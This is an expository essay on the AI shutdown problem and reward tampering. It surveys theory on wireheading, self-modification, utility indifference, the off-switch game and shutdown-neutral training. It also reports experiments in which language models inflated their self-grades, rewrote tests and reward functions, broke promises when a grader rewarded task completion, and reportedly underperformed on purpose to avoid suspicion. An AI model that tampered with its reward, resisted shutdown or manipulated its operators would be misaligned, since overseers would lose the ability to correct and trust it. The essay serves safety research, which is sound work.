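$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k).$$

An ignorant agent predicts that it will keep following its current policy however it modifies itself, while a realistic agent predicts how its modified self would actually act.

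Suppose the chess agent earns an average of 0.5 per step by playing well, and would earn 0.1 if it stopped caring about its moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant reward is worth ten times its size. The agents then value the two options as follows:

| Agent | Keeping its utility function | Replacing it with a constant 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
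| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each type of agent. For a hedonistic agent, replacing its utility function with a constant 1 is always optimal, because no plan can be worth more than the maximum utility at every step. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its false success. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anybody shuts it down. An ignorant agent values modifying itself and not modifying itself equally, so it may damage itself by accident.

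A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will change only to policies that do equally well by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The newer theorem covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. It assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, which is a strong assumption for a system that is still learning about itself.

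The formulas also show why an extreme penalty helps so little. A hedonistic agent uses its new utility function to judge even the step at which it modifies itself. If the penalty is in the old function and the new one always returns 1, the penalty never counts, however large it is. For an ignorant agent, the smallest penalty is enough to break the tie. A realistic agent already protects its goals without a penalty, and resists corrections to them. If its goals come from a learning process that keeps changing its utility function, it will even want to modify itself to stop learning.

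Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the choice with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The paper works out what several kinds of agent would do:

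- An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees how a change would affect its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges by its current function but plans as if it would always keep that function doesn't avoid the user or touch the reward squares. It ends up collecting diamonds.
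- An agent that treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds.

A severe penalty on any change to the reward function would make an agent behave like the rock collector, since the user's correction is also a change. The third agent accepts correction because it ignores how the correction will affect its later behaviour, but for the same reason it won't protect its reward function against accidents. The fourth agent can plan for corrections, but it might interrogate the user forcefully to get information.

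### The delusion box

An agent that keeps its utility function can still feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Researchers call this wireheading, raising the measured reward by interfering with the reward signal or its source instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves and forgot to eat.

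Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model this with a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent sends the box a program $d$, and the box uses it to change the environment's output $o^e$ into what the agent observes:

$$o = d(o^e).$$

At first, the program leaves everything as it is. A reward-maximising agent can replace it with one that always reports a reward of 1, the maximum. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability $P$ that the box exists, and expects a reward of $\bar r$ if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Doing without it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which allows for a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

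$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If the agent expects an honest reward of 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure that the box exists. If it expects only 0.1, it will use the box by the time it is 53% sure. A penalty that lowers the honest reward therefore leads the agent to use the box when it is less sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that agents that seek a goal or try to predict their observations will also use the box. Only their knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently use it, because it learns nothing new about the world from false observations. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, an agent that seeks only knowledge has no particular reason to do other tasks, such as delivering parcels.

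They then let the environment change the agent's code, and introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the same as it was at the start and 0 otherwise. They argue that the best possible reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like this survival agent in one special case, where the only alternative to the agent's original code is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to report 0. While the original code is running, the agent can set the reward to 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. It can still see outside the box, so it can defend itself. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

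Once an agent can give itself the maximum reward, the only thing left for it to protect is its ability to keep doing so. The result is survival fetishism, even without a penalty on shutdown.

The survival agent also resembles an agent that gives lexicographic priority to a ban on changes to its code. Ring and Orseau describe how this can prevent learning. Suppose an action appears to make the environment delete the agent's code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent considers that likely enough, it will never try the action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

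### When a larger penalty leads to tampering

Suppose the delivery robot has an off switch on its side that a hard knock could break. A sensor detects a broken switch and sends the robot a penalty. A normal round gives a reward of 10 and has a 5% chance of breaking the switch. Driving carefully reduces the reward by 2 and cuts the chance to 1%. Disconnecting the sensor reduces the reward by 5 and stops the penalty from ever reaching the robot.

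| Action | Expected reward with a penalty of −100 | Expected reward with a penalty of −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal round | 5 | −40 |
| Driving carefully | 7 | −2 |
| Disconnecting the sensor | 5 | 5 |

With a penalty of −100, the robot drives carefully, as the designer hoped, but with a penalty of −1,000, it disconnects the sensor. Careful driving leaves a 1% chance of the penalty, so its expected loss grows with the penalty. Disconnecting the sensor removes that chance in exchange for a fixed loss. In this example, the robot drives carefully if the penalty is between 50 and 300, and disconnects the sensor if it is larger.

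The designer could add a second penalty for disconnecting the sensor, but something has to detect the disconnection and send that penalty, and the robot may be able to block that as well.

The result changes if the robot's utility depends on whether the switch is broken in the world. Disconnecting the sensor then lowers utility by 5 and leaves the risk at 5%, so with a penalty of −1,000 its expected utility is −45. The robot drives carefully instead, which has an expected utility of −2. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the difference by separating the inner reward $\check r$ from the observed reward $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ stands for any tampering in the state $s$. If the agent sets its sensor to always report 1, $r$ is 1 whatever the value of $\check r$, which benefits an agent that maximises $r$ but not one that cares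 about $\check r$.

Hibbard favours utility functions defined over the agent's model of the world as the natural way to avoid wireheading. This approach requires an accurate model, but he argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways. He gives the example that if he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

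That is a fair reply to a general worry about bad models, but it doesn't help with an extreme penalty, because a tiny error in the model can then decide what the robot does. Even with a perfect model, a large enough penalty will make the robot guard the switch against its own engineers. Defining the penalty over the world prevents the robot from gaining by falsifying the signal, but gives it a reason to control the world instead.

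### What Nayebi's Proposition 1 rules out

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines shutdown and reward tampering in an impossibility result. It concerns agents that see only part of the state of their environment and maximise a discounted sum of rewards. The environments have three special features:

- An action called OFF takes the agent to a permanent state with a reward of 0.
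- An action called REWIRE permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant $\bar r$, which is more than twice the largest reward that the ordinary reward function $R$ can give.
- There are catastrophic states that people consider bad, but in which $R$ gives a positive reward for every action.

Proposition 1 is that no single reward function can make an agent satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata across all such environments.

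OFF is worth 0, so the agent won't choose it when carrying on is worth more than 0. REWIRE is worth $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. If the largest ordinary reward is 10, $\bar r$ is 21 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, then working without rewiring is worth at most 100 and REWIRE is worth 210. The agent therefore rewires itself as soon as it can.

For the third part, Nayebi adds a state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and gives it a reward of $\bar r/2$. With the same numbers, that reward is 10.5, more than any ordinary reward, so the agent goes through the catastrophe. But adding this state breaks the proposition's condition, because 21 isn't more than twice 10.5. Also, an agent that could still use REWIRE would prefer that to the catastrophe.

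Nayebi concludes that the agent violates the second desideratum, which forbids an incentive to prevent a button press, and the fifth, which requires it to pursue its normal goal otherwise. The evidence that it violates the second is indirect. OFF is an action the agent takes, and the first part shows only that the agent declines to take it, which the third desideratum requires when nobody has asked it to switch itself off. REWIRE is stronger evidence because it gives a positive reward forever, so the agent prefers it to OFF whenever it is available, even after somebody has pressed the button.

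The result also depends on when the rewards change. In the proof, the agent receives $\bar r$ from the step at which it chooses REWIRE, so it never receives a penalty attached to that action. If it received a penalty of −1,000 at that step and the constant only afterwards, REWIRE would be worth −1,000 + 0.9 × 210 = −811, and the agent would avoid it. A large penalty on tampering can therefore work if the agent can't block it in time, though not in the catastrophic states, where the proposition assumes that every action earns a positive reward.

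The proposition rules out relying on a single reward signal wherever the agent can gain more by overwriting that signal than by acting honestly, but it doesn't show that every reward function fails in every environment. The argument about REWIRE also doesn't apply to an agent that judges the future by its current reward function, because such an agent doesn't count $\bar r$ as reward. Nayebi's solution replaces the single reward with five ranked objectives.

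### Reward tampering in trained models

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, built something close to a delusion box. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. The tasks were classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and writing one-sentence summaries of news stories. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

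- In the control condition, the model didn't grade itself, and an external score determined its reward.
- In the "honest" condition, it graded itself, but the external score still determined its reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, its own grade was its reward.

On the summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, so it was overconfident even without control over its reward, but much more so with it. The gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic while getting 75% of the answers right, which suggests a model can learn the task and tamper with its reward at the same time.

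The experiment isolates the cause well, because the honest and selfgrade conditions differ only in what determines the reward. But the model tampered by writing down a high number, which training can reinforce even if the model understands nothing about its reward. The rewards also stayed between 0 and 1, so the experiment doesn't test whether a severe penalty would increase tampering.

Other researchers give models access to the program that scores them. In the coding tests of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model with permission to edit its evaluator rewrites the test function, replacing the checks with print statements that always pass. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to exploit. Some of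 the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of attempts, but neither retraining the models against exploiting the tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review cautions that ordinary training may never include such a series of tasks.

Models can also exploit a reward without tampering with it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds designed for safety research. Without training on these tasks, leading models achieved high visible rewards but did worse on hidden safety objectives, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

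Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether trained models pursue the reward signal itself. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. For each version, they trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader (the program that scores the model) rewards finishing the task, and another copy on invented documents saying that it rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

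The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's behaviour had come to depend more on the grader's supposed preference. Højmark and colleagues also compared an ordinary version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with one trained to hack its rewards. On average, the ordinary version shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points, and the reward-hacking version by 86.

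None of these models tampered with the grader in this test, but a model that follows the grader's preferences over its developers' has a motive to do so. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

They also warn that penalising bad behaviour in training may not remove the motive. The model may learn only that the grader punishes this behaviour in this setting, and keep its general strategy of doing whatever the grader rewards. A larger penalty would reinforce the same lesson.

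## Making an agent neutral about shutdown

A penalty is meant to outweigh an agent's reasons for interfering with its off switch. Soares and colleagues thought designers should instead build agents that never have such reasons. One way is to compensate the agent for whatever it loses by being shut down. Another is to leave it unsure what people want, so that a shutdown command gives it useful information. A more recent proposal is to train it to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time.

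### Compensation for shutdown

Assigning a fixed value to shutdown can't keep an agent neutral, because the value it expects from continuing to run changes. Suppose an agent starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It now expects to achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a new reason to resist shutdown.

Utility indifference, a technique proposed by Stuart Armstrong, adds a term that changes with the agent's expectations. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent receives $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if somebody does, where $a_1$ is the agent's first action. Let $v_N(a_1)$ be the expected value of $U_N$ given that action and no press, and $v_S(a_1)$ the expected value of $U_S$ given that action and a press. The agent is indifferent if both cases are worth the same:

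$$v_N(a_1) = v_S(a_1) + f(a_1), \quad\text{so}\quad f(a_1) = v_N(a_1) - v_S(a_1).$$

The first part of $f$ pays the agent what it would have expected without a press, which removes the incentive to prevent one. The second part takes away what it expects from $U_S$, which removes the incentive to cause one. If $p$ is the probability of a press, the expected utility of the action is

$$(1-p)\,v_N(a_1) + p\,\big(v_S(a_1) + v_N(a_1) - v_S(a_1)\big) = v_N(a_1).$$

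The probability of a press has dropped out, so the agent won't give up any task value to change it.

For the robot with a shutdown value of −1,000, a normal round is worth 10, and arguing with the operator or blocking the fire exit lowers that to 9. The compensation is 1,010 for the normal round and 1,009 for each of the other two actions. The three actions therefore score 10, 9 and 9, and the robot does its normal round. Without compensation, it would have given up 449 units to make a press less likely.

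The robot still shuts down when somebody presses the button. The compensation depends only on its first action, so it is already fixed by then, and the robot chooses its second action based on $U_S$ alone.

Compensation can cancel a penalty of any finite size, but not a penalty of −∞, because $f$ would have to be +∞ and the sum of the two is undefined.

### The coin and the arm

The agent's score is $v_N(a_1)$, so it acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show how this can go wrong. The agent gets a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if tails. It can either watch the coin or build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

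If the agent watches, the coin is equally likely to land either way when nobody presses the button, so

$$E[U] = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5.$$

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Given no press, heads is certain, so

$$E[U] = 1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10.$$

The arm only ensures that the agent gets compensation whenever the coin lands tails, based on the cases in which the coin lands heads, and it doesn't affect the coin itself.

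An agent can use the same trick to make a bad gamble score well. Suppose the delivery robot can replace its normal round, worth 10, with a scheme that has a one in 1,000 chance of delivering 100 parcels and otherwise delivers none. The scheme delivers 0.1 parcels on average, but it scores 100 if the robot also arranges to be shut down whenever the scheme fails, so the robot prefers it to the normal round.

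If the robot can't reach its own button, it may commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people will press the button for it. If it expects its operators to shut it down after good luck (something that $U_N$ scores highly), it also has a reason to change how they react.

### Successors that ignore the button

Theorem 6 of the same paper concerns an agent that builds other machines and has to choose between two first actions. One is better for the task by $\varepsilon$. The other is better by $\delta$ according to $U_S$ if the button is pressed, for example because it keeps a new machine able to shut down. An agent with the compensating term prefers the action that is better for the task, however small $\varepsilon$ and however large $\delta$.

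Suppose the robot is writing software for a second delivery vehicle. Making the vehicle obey shutdown commands takes a little time and lowers the value of the round from 10 to 9.99. To guard against vehicles that keep running after a shutdown command, the designer has $U_S$ assign −1,000,000 to a press that leaves a vehicle running and 0 to one that stops everything. But if the robot skips the extra work, the compensation rises to 1,000,010, which cancels the penalty exactly. Skipping the work therefore scores 10 rather than 9.99, so the robot builds a vehicle that can't be stopped.

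The compensating term therefore removes penalties that the designer wanted to keep. It cancels the robot's incentive to avoid shutdown, but also any incentive to prepare for it. Soares and colleagues trace this to a conflict between two of their desiderata. An agent can't behave exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser before the shutdown button is pressed if it must also use resources to keep its successors obedient.

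### Attempts at repair

*Utility indifference*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes Armstrong's first proposal, which compensated the agent with the difference between the best it could expect under the normal utility function and the best it could expect under the shutdown function. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein objected that if the agent repeatedly recalculates this difference, any damage to its future performance under the shutdown function increases its compensation. If it doesn't account for the recalculation, it will disapprove of what its later self does. According to Soares and colleagues, a later version by Armstrong avoids the problem of Theorem 6 but still leads agents to act as if they had false beliefs and to take bad gambles.

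Arbital also considers an agent that treats the probability of a button press as fixed, say at 25%, whatever it does. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent can take control of the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the asteroid had only a 25% chance of hitting, because it has fixed the probability of a press at 25%. This is the coin problem again, since the agent still treats the button as evidence about the asteroid.

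Olah and Taylor proposed cutting that link. Their agent considers what would happen if something outside the situation set the button to "pressed" or "not pressed", regardless of what normally causes a press. In *Human Control*, this approach is called causal indifference. In the version given there, the agent maximises

$$E[R^N \mid do(\text{no press})] + E[R^S \mid do(\text{press})],$$

where $R^N$ and $R^S$ are its normal and shutdown utilities, and "do" marks a change imposed from outside.

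The arm no longer adds anything to the robot's expected utility, because the coin still has an even chance of landing tails if something else sets the button to "not pressed". The robot also builds the obedient vehicle, because building it scores 9.99 + 0 and skipping the work scores 10 − 1,000,000. The penalty for a failed shutdown therefore gives the robot a reason to prepare for a press without giving it a reason to prevent one.

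The designer may still need an extreme penalty. *Human Control* proves that, under certain assumptions, this kind of agent obeys if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough. The penalty used in the proof depends on the smallest nonzero chance of disobedience in any plan available to the agent. If the normal task is worth at most 10 and some available plan disobeys one shutdown press in a million, the proof uses a penalty above 20 million. A robot with that penalty would give up its entire round to lower the risk of a failed shutdown by one in two million.

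Arbital raises the separate worry that an agent reasoning like this might misjudge its situation because it ignores real connections between the button and other events. For example, operators might press the button because the depot is on fire, but a robot planning for a press imposed from outside has no reason to plan for a fire as well.

### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, keeps the idea of compensation but changes when the agent calculates it. If $x$ is the situation in which somebody has just pressed the button, the agent receives

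$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x).$$

Here $V_N(x)$ is the utility an agent pursuing the normal goal could expect from that point on, and $V_S(x)$ is the same quantity for the shutdown goal. In the coin example, an agent that has already seen tails could gain nothing more from the coin, so it receives no compensation for it. The arm leaves the agent's expected utility at 5.

Holtman tested this in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People are thinking about ending petrol production, and unless the agent interferes, they will press a button at the end of the sixth step. After that, the agent loses 2 for each petrol car. At each step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

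Without compensation, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. With $f_c$, it never lobbied, even when one act of lobbying could move the button press by five steps. It built petrol cars until the button press and electric cars afterwards.

However, compensation alone gave the agent no reason to keep the equipment it would need after the button press. In one simulation, it could have kept its ability to build electric cars by making one car fewer. It didn't, and after losing that ability it produced nothing. Holtman solved this by subtracting 10,000 from the reward at every step where an agent with the shutdown goal could not earn at least 5. The agent then protected the electric line. It also chose to build a second assembly line that it could stop, whereas before it had been indifferent between that and one it couldn't stop.

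This penalty doesn't depend on when the button is pressed, so it doesn't make the agent lobby. But it protects only what the designer thought to measure. In the simulation, the shutdown goal counts finished cars, so the agent has no incentive to make sure it can stop a machine that makes only engines. Holtman expected capable agents to keep control of their helpers anyway, because they might need to give the helpers new tasks, and relied on this expectation for the condition about successors.

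Holtman also tried a large penalty on changes to the agent's reward function. Without the penalty, the agent agreed to delete its compensation term for a bribe of six petrol cars. With a penalty of 10,000, the bribe had to be 5,006 cars. Holtman warned that if the penalty were too large, an agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites, and an attacker could get two cars from it with a barely credible threat to change the function.

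The paper proves that the agent is corrigible in a broad class of simulated worlds, but the proof excludes worlds in which something can overpower or bribe the agent into changing its reward function. The simulated agent also predicts the consequences of its actions perfectly, which no real system can do.

Some learning algorithms need less modification. Orseau and Armstrong studied whether agents that learn by trial and error would learn to avoid interruptions. As Arbital explains, Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid them, because it values each situation by the best action available there, even if an interruption stopped the agent from taking it. A related algorithm called Sarsa learns from what happened, so it may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change fixes this. These results cover agents that can't rewrite their own programs.

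### When interference has other benefits

Compensation removes the incentive to change whether somebody presses the button, but an agent may have other reasons to interfere with it. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it lowered production in that step by 1%, but was willing to do either when it raised production by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends making interference difficult, for example with a button that counts as pressed whenever the agent stops receiving messages signed with a secret key.

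Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found the same weakness in a version of utility indifference that compensates an agent only once it reaches a place where people can shut it down. The agent goes through that place and accepts shutdown if going around would leave it slightly worse off, but it avoids the button if going around would leave it slightly better off, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

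The compensation could instead match the most the agent could get by avoiding shutdown. But then the agent would always be indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative, so nothing would determine which it chose. A designer could break this tie by making the agent do whatever the human recommends. Carey objects that the agent would then defer every time it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

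An agent can also manipulate people for reasons unrelated to the button. In an example from *Human Control*, a person would prefer the agent to shut down half the time, and will ask it to do so at the right times unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation also increases the agent's normal reward. An agent with utility indifference and one with causal indifference would both manipulate the person, then obey whatever instruction the person gives. The person's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

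*Human Control* therefore requires more than obedience. The person must also ask for shutdown whenever it is needed, and the agent must not make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do harm. The paper describes an algorithm that enforces all three conditions directly, but using it requires knowing what the person values, and a designer who could supply that information would have much less need for an off switch.

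### Uncertainty about what people want

In the off-switch game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is considering an action worth $U_a$ to a human. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0. Because the robot is uncertain about $U_a$, it may learn something about it from the human's decision.

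Let $\pi(U_a)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U_a$. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{E[U_a],\,0\}.$$

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2. A rational human allows the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot waits, and $\Delta$ is 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

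People make mistakes, which reduces the incentive. If the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$. The robot still waits if $e$ is below 40%, but otherwise it does at least as well by acting without asking. For a robot whose beliefs about $U_a$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the general condition for waiting is

$$\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma^2}\Pr(C) < E\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU_a}\right].$$

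$\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The right-hand side measures how strongly, on average, the human's willingness to allow the action increases with the action's value. A robot that is nearly certain has a small $\sigma^2$, which makes the left-hand side large, and an erratic human makes the right-hand side small. In the paper's example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it has to do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to switch it off.

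### The same game with a penalty on being off

These results depend on the value of 0 for being off. Suppose the designer adds a penalty, so that the robot values being off at $c$, while the human still judges the action by $U_a$ alone. With a rational human, waiting replaces every harmful action with a shutdown, so the gain from waiting rather than acting is

$$\Pr(U_a < 0)\,\big(c - E[U_a \mid U_a < 0]\big).$$

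The robot prefers waiting to acting only if $c$ is higher than the average value of the actions that the human would stop. In the example, that average is −10. If $c$ is −1,000, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1,000) = −394 and acting is worth 2, so the robot acts without asking. It would do the same if it were 99% sure that the human would approve, because waiting would be worth −0.1 and acting 9.8.

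With a penalty of −∞, waiting is worth −∞ if there is any chance that the human will press the switch. Acting without asking has a finite value if it rules out shutdown, so the robot acts. This happens even if the human is perfectly rational and the robot knows it. More uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot thinks the human might press the switch only when it doubts the action. A large bonus for being off is also a problem, because the robot switches itself off if $c$ is above 10.

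A robot lets a human switch it off because it values shutdown as she does. If both valued shutdown at −∞, she would never press the switch, and the robot could safely wait for her decision. But if only the robot has this penalty, their goals differ, so her decision to switch it off no longer shows that being off is better by the robot's own standards.

### Doubts about deference

Sven Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. One is that the agent might not value learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their proof resembles the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. That theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility. An agent that follows another rule, such as giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, may prefer not to receive free information.

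Neth's other reason is that a value-learning agent might not be certain that it will learn what people want. If it thinks the human's choice is a poor guide, it may expect to do better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. With other sources available, a robot might disable its off switch, gather information elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

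Carey tested what happens if the designer makes a programming error. The system is told that a person's values depend on a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but not which value it has. It can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error has turned this formula into $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty system then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says. The result is −50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if all the other cases produced the maximum of 2, the average would be negative.

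Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty system is sure that the person is wrong to use it. If the designer instead programs the system to shut down whenever the person tells it to, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. This works only if the system can't avoid the place where it would receive the command. Otherwise, the average is negative again.

Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where every other precaution has failed, so it should rely on as little of the system as possible, such as one small module that someone has checked. But the off-switch game requires the system's entire model of what people might want to be good enough for it to learn from them.

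*Human Control* gives an example in which an agent learns from a person but still exploits them. The person reports one of three preferences, and the agent can manipulate the person, which may distort the report. If the agent thinks it knows how manipulation affects the report, it gains by manipulating the person and then correcting for the distortion it expects. If it is wrong about the effect, the expected result is −2/3. An agent that left the person alone and did as they asked would achieve 2/3 either way.

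### No preference between short and long runs

Thornley's Second Theorem, which limits how far an agent can lack preferences about shutdown, assumes that the agent can compare every pair of options. Thornley proposes dropping that assumption in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a complete run of the agent, and its length is how long the agent operates before shutdown.

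Suppose the delivery robot may have a short day, ending at noon, or a long one. Under POST, it prefers a short day with four parcels to a short day with three, and a long day with ten parcels to a long day with nine. It has no preference between any short day and any long day.

This isn't indifference, since one more parcel on the short day wouldn't make the robot prefer the short day. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete.

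POST by itself covers only complete runs whose length is known. The robot normally has to choose between actions that could each lead to a short or a long day. Thornley adds conditions on how the agent treats such mixtures, and derives a property that he calls Neutrality+: the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. Suppose it has these options:

| Action | Chance of a short day | Parcels on a short day | Parcels on a long day |
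|---|---|---|---|
| Normal round | 50% | 4 | 10 |
| Arguing with the operator | 10% | 3 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser expects 7 parcels from the normal round and 8.4 from arguing, so it argues. The neutral robot compares short days only with short days and long days only with long days. Arguing yields one parcel fewer in both comparisons. It also makes a short day less likely, but the robot gives that no weight, so it does its normal round.

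A penalty of −1,000 on every short day makes no difference to this robot. The short days are now worth −996 and −997, and the normal round is still better by one. But with a penalty of −∞, every short day would be worth −∞ under the usual arithmetic, so the robot would have no reason to deliver any parcels on short days.

Like compensation, neutrality doesn't stop an agent from interfering with shutdown for other benefits. The robot would block the operator's way if doing so let it deliver an extra parcel on both short and long days. If interference had no benefit or drawback, the robot would have no preference and might interfere by chance. The proposal therefore relies on interference usually having some drawback for the agent, such as lost time or energy.

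The coin problem can also return, depending on how the agent estimates what it would achieve on a day of a given length. Suppose it has a ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100 parcels. It expects one parcel from the ticket on a short day and one on a long day. If it arranges to be shut down whenever the ticket loses, it wins on every long day. An agent that used ordinary conditional probabilities and gave both lengths equal weight would then calculate a total of 100 expected parcels across the two lengths, up from 2. It could avoid this error by reasoning about days whose length was fixed by something outside the situation, which is also how causal indifference avoids it.

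### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to be neutral about shutdown. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could usually make a run longer by pressing a button that delayed shutdown.

An agent rewarded only for coins learns to choose whichever run length yields the most. The researchers therefore adjusted the reward in two ways. First, they based it on the fraction of the maximum possible coins that the agent collected for the length it chose, so collecting the maximum in a short run counted as much as doing so in a long one. Second, they had the agent play the same grid many times in a row and reduced its reward for a given length the more often it chose that length. The agent did best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as possible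 each time.

The trained agents learned to do both. Agents trained only to collect coins did well at collecting them but kept choosing the same length.

The random choices are meant as evidence that the agent lacks a preference, since an agent that preferred one length would reliably choose it. But the training rewards variety directly, so an agent might learn to vary its choices while still having a preference in the theory's sense. The grids are also far simpler than a situation in which an agent could deceive its operators, and the trained agent still presses the delay button about half the time. The experiment shows that the reward can produce the intended pattern of choices, but it doesn't test whether a more capable agent would refuse to give something up for a longer run when the stakes were high.

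### The cost in performance

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make systems worse at their tasks. He thinks researchers can't judge whether this loss in performance is justified until they establish how much agents would resist shutdown, and why.

In simple models, these methods do reduce the agent's performance. Holtman's agent had to plan as if no one would press the button, because otherwise it would have had a reason to lobby. It therefore stopped production during the sixth step to improve a petrol line it would never use, even though it could predict that people would press the button at the end of that step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces,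 especially when it has more actions to choose from.

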